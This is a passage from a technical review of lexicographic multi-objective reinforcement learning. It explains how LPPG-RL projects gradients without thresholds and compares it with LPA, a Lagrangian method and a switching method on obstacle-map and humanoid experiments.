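Uchibe and Doya's experiments also give some evidence about switching between objectives. One of their comparison methods followed the gradient of a violated constraint if there was one, and otherwise the gradient of the main reward, much as LPA does in its first step. The task had three states and three constraints, and the best policy earned exactly the threshold value of 0 on each constraint. Over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes, the switching method learned to meet the constraints but failed to maximise the main reward. The projection method found the best policy. Noise in the estimated averages kept producing apparent violations, so the switching method rarely followed the main reward's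 gradient. A threshold that the agent could only just meet therefore interfered with learning the main reward much as an unreachable one would.

### Doing without thresholds

*LPPG-RL*, from November 2025, keeps the idea of projecting gradients but removes the thresholds. It follows the strict lexicographic order and tries to improve each objective without lowering those above it, whatever level they have reached. With $M$ objectives, each update works like this:

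1. Estimate the gradient $g_i$ of every objective.
2. Draw a number $N$ from 1 to $M$ at random, each with equal probability.
3. Find the direction $d$ closest to $g_N$ that satisfies $g_i \cdot d \ge 0$ for every objective from 1 to $N$.
4. If only $d = 0$ qualifies, reduce $N$ by one and repeat step 3.

The paper calls the random draw "subproblem exploration". Take three objectives with gradients $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and suppose the draw gives $N = 3$. Every nonzero direction lowers at least one objective, so the algorithm drops the third and tries $N = 2$. The closest direction to $(-1, 1)$ that does not lower the first objective is $(0, 1)$. This step improves the second objective, leaves the first unchanged and lowers the third.

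An objective that the agent cannot fully achieve thus does not cause deadlock. With four objectives, the draw selects the top one in a quarter of the updates on average, and the others are still selected even if the top one never reaches a satisfactory level. At the top objective's maximum, its gradient is zero and does not rule out any direction, so the second objective can break ties. With exact gradients, *LPPG-RL* would choose D over B in the test case.

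Like the methods of Skalse and colleagues, though, it cannot stop improving an objective once that objective reaches a sufficient level. It has an optional allowance for small losses on higher-ranked objectives, but the allowance renews at every update, so it does not limit the total loss.

In step 3, correcting a direction for one objective can spoil the correction for another. In the example, adjusting $(-1, -1)$ first for the top objective and then for the second gives $(-0.5, -0.5)$, which lowers the top objective again. *LPPG-RL* uses Dykstra's projection algorithm, which cycles through the conditions and keeps track of earlier corrections until the direction satisfies them all. With three objectives, this took 0.93 milliseconds per search, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver. With 50 goals on the map, Dykstra's algorithm was only slightly faster, and with 100 the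 fastest solver was slightly faster.

The paper proves convergence to a local or global lexicographic optimum if, among other conditions, the step size is at most

$$\min_i \frac{2\,g_i \cdot d}{L_i\,\lVert d\rVert^2},$$

where $L_i$ limits how fast the slope of objective $i$ can change. In the example, $d = (0, 1)$ is at a right angle to the top gradient, so $g_1 \cdot d = 0$ and the largest permitted step is zero. Whenever the projection has to bend the direction, it produces such a right angle, and the theorem then allows no movement at all. In practice the algorithm takes ordinary steps and risks the small losses that LPA's cone is there to prevent.

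### A map with an obstacle

The main experiments use a simulated agent on a square map. Its objectives, in order of priority, are to stay within the boundary, to avoid an obstacle and to reach one or two goals. Each method trained for a million steps, with ten runs per task. These are the average returns on the version with two goals. They leave out the boundary objective, which every method achieved.

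| Method | Obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 0 | 631 | 246, not achieved |
| Lagrangian method | −10, not achieved | 753 | 382, not achieved |
| *LPPG-RL* without the random draw | 0 | 199, not achieved | 604 |
| *LPPG-RL* | 0 | 587 | 459 |

LPA's result is the closest published evidence for the deadlock expected from its first step. According to *LPPG-RL*, LPA got stuck on the first goal because suitable thresholds are hard to set without prior knowledge. Its return on the second goal had a standard deviation of 604, which suggests that some runs moved on to it and others did not. With the goals in the opposite order, the return on the lower-ranked one was $-39$ with a standard deviation of only 11, so probably no run moved on. The experiment does not show whether the threshold was impossible for any policy to reach or whether LPA just had not reached it after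 a million steps.

Without the random draw, *LPPG-RL* achieved the second goal but not the first, a priority inversion. According to the paper, the agent visited only a small part of the map early on, which biased its gradient estimates and made directions that would harm the first goal appear harmless. Training each level of the ranking with equal frequency led the agent to visit the areas that mattered for the higher-ranked goals.

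The comparison is less one-sided than the paper suggests. Its verdicts depend on whether a method achieved each objective, which reintroduces a threshold. Under a strict lexicographic comparison of the averages, the Lagrangian method would rank first on the two-goal task, even though it failed to avoid the obstacle, because it scored 100 on the boundary objective, against 98 for LPA and 96 for *LPPG-RL*. The paper attributes such small shortfalls to leftover exploration noise, and the gap of 4 is no larger than the standard deviation of *LPPG-RL*'s runs. The evidence for *LPPG-RL* is stronger on the one-goal map, where only its full version avoided the obstacle. Its return for reaching the goal was 427, against 704 to 740 for the methods that went through the obstacle.

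A second experiment used a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. Over five runs, *LPPG-RL* scored 108 for forward movement, compared with 62 for an agent trained on a weighted sum, and its energy use was 16 compared with 27. It scored lower for staying upright, at 543 compared with 571. The paper attributes the lower score to the random draw, which devotes only part of the training to the top objective. The gap is within the variation between runs, but if it is real, the agent gave up some performance on its most important objective to do better on the other two.
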